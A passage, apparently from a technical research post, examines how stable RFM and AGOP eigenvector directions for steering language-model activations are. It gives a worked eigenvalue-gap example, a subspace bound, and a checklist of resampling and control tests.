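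None of these three studies tested RFMs, and apparently no published study has tested whether an RFM returns similar directions from two samples of prompts. Davarmanesh and colleagues included RFMs but measured steering scores, not the agreement between vectors. When two classes have the same covariance, an RFM that fits accurately approaches the direction of a probe, so it might be as unstable as one. With a heavy penalty and a large bandwidth, it instead approaches the difference in means, which was more stable, so the RFM might be too.

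### Two nearly equal eigenvalues

RFMs also have a source of instability that probes and difference in means lack. A small change in the data can rotate the AGOP's leading eigenvector by a large angle if the two largest eigenvalues are close.

Suppose that the AGOP of a three-dimensional function is diag(1, 0.98, 0.1). Its leading eigenvector points along the first coordinate. A finite sample might add an error of 0.02 to the off-diagonal entry for the first two coordinates, so that the upper left part of the matrix has rows

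(1, 0.02)
(0.02, 0.98)

For a matrix with diagonal entries a and b and off-diagonal entry e, the leading eigenvector turns by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2e/(a − b)

The right-hand side is 0.04/0.02 = 2, so θ is about 32 degrees. If a second sample has an error of −0.02, its eigenvector turns 32 degrees the other way. The two vectors are (0.85, 0.53, 0) and (0.85, −0.53, 0), about 63 degrees apart, even though each matrix entry is within 0.02 of its true value. If the language model's later layers responded only to the second coordinate, the two vectors would steer the model in opposite directions.

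The plane of the first two coordinates is the same in both samples. An error of 0.02 between the first and third coordinates would tilt it by only about 1.3 degrees, because their eigenvalues differ by 0.9. If the second eigenvalue were 0.5 instead of 0.98, the leading eigenvector would turn by only 2.3 degrees.

Theorems about the AGOP accordingly make claims about subspaces. The result of Zhu and colleagues concerns the span of the top eigenvectors and does not identify each one. *Awakening of the Buddha* (2026), a paper on how subspaces are learned, includes a bound that holds for a finite gap. Suppose that the average squared slope is at least a in every direction within an r-dimensional relevant subspace, and that the slopes in all irrelevant directions add up to at most β, which is smaller than a. If φ is the largest angle between the relevant subspace and the span of the top r eigenvectors,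 then

sin²φ ≤ β/a

With β/a = 0.05, φ is at most 13 degrees. In high dimensions the condition is strict, because β is the sum of thousands of small contributions. With 4,094 irrelevant eigenvalues of 0.01, as in the earlier example, β would be about 41 and the bound would be uninformative.

Close eigenvalues are most likely to cause problems when a concept occupies several dimensions, and *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) lists such concepts among the cases where RFMs are especially useful. For detection, one can keep all the eigenvectors with close eigenvalues, since a predictor trained on the projections can combine them in any way. Steering with one vector requires choosing a direction within their span. One could project the difference between the class means onto the span, which gives the same vector whatever basis the eigenvectors form, but this fails when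 the class means are equal.

### Signs and settings

Davarmanesh and colleagues choose each eigenvector's sign from the correlation between its projections and the labels, which is reliable when that correlation is strong. With 400 prompts, the sample correlation typically differs from the true one by about 0.05. If the true correlation is 0.3, the sample correlation will almost never be negative, but if it is 0.03, the sample correlation will be negative about 27% of the time. Each layer's sign is chosen separately, and a layer with the wrong sign pushes in the opposite direction from the others.

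An RFM's direction also depends on its bandwidth, penalty and number of rounds. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* takes the leading eigenvector from whichever predictor does best, as most experiments with RFMs do. With few examples, this choice can be close to arbitrary. With 80 validation prompts, one prompt changes the accuracy by 1.25 points, so several predictors may tie. Ties are especially likely when yes-or-no labels record whether a prompt began with a prefix, because such labels are probably easy to predict. The tied predictors can have quite different AGOPs.

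The recursion can add to the problem, since each round's errors affect the next round's distances. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) proposes averaging M over successive rounds to stabilize training. Wrong labels can also damage the matrices, at least in modular arithmetic, where Pasternak found that they harmed those of RFMs more than those of neural networks.

### Checks for a careful user

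Most of these problems are easy to test for. The language model has to produce the activations only once, and fitting RFMs at every layer of a small model takes less than a minute, so 50 repetitions take less than an hour.

- Resample the prompts. Compute directions from separate halves, keep prompts on the same topic together, and repeat the search for settings in each half. Ignore the sign when comparing eigenvectors, and do not average them before aligning their signs.
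- Look at the eigenvalues. If the first two are close, compare subspaces instead of single vectors. When the columns of V₁ and V₂ are the top eigenvectors from two samples, the singular values of V₁ᵀV₂ are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. In the example above, the leading eigenvectors have a cosine of 0.45, but both of these singular values are 1.
- Shuffle the labels and run the whole procedure again. An AGOP has a leading eigenvector even when the labels are random, and the directions may agree between halves simply because the activations vary mostly in a few dimensions. The agreement with real labels should be clearly higher.
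- Test on new phrasing. A direction learned from prompts with one prefix may represent the wording of the prefix, so the test texts should express the concept in other ways.
- Compare the direction with those for sentence length, topic and other properties that may differ between the two groups of prompts.
- Try several tokens, and give every method the same choice. Include difference in means and random directions, choose the steering strength on separate prompts, and report the results for all the tokens and not just the best one.
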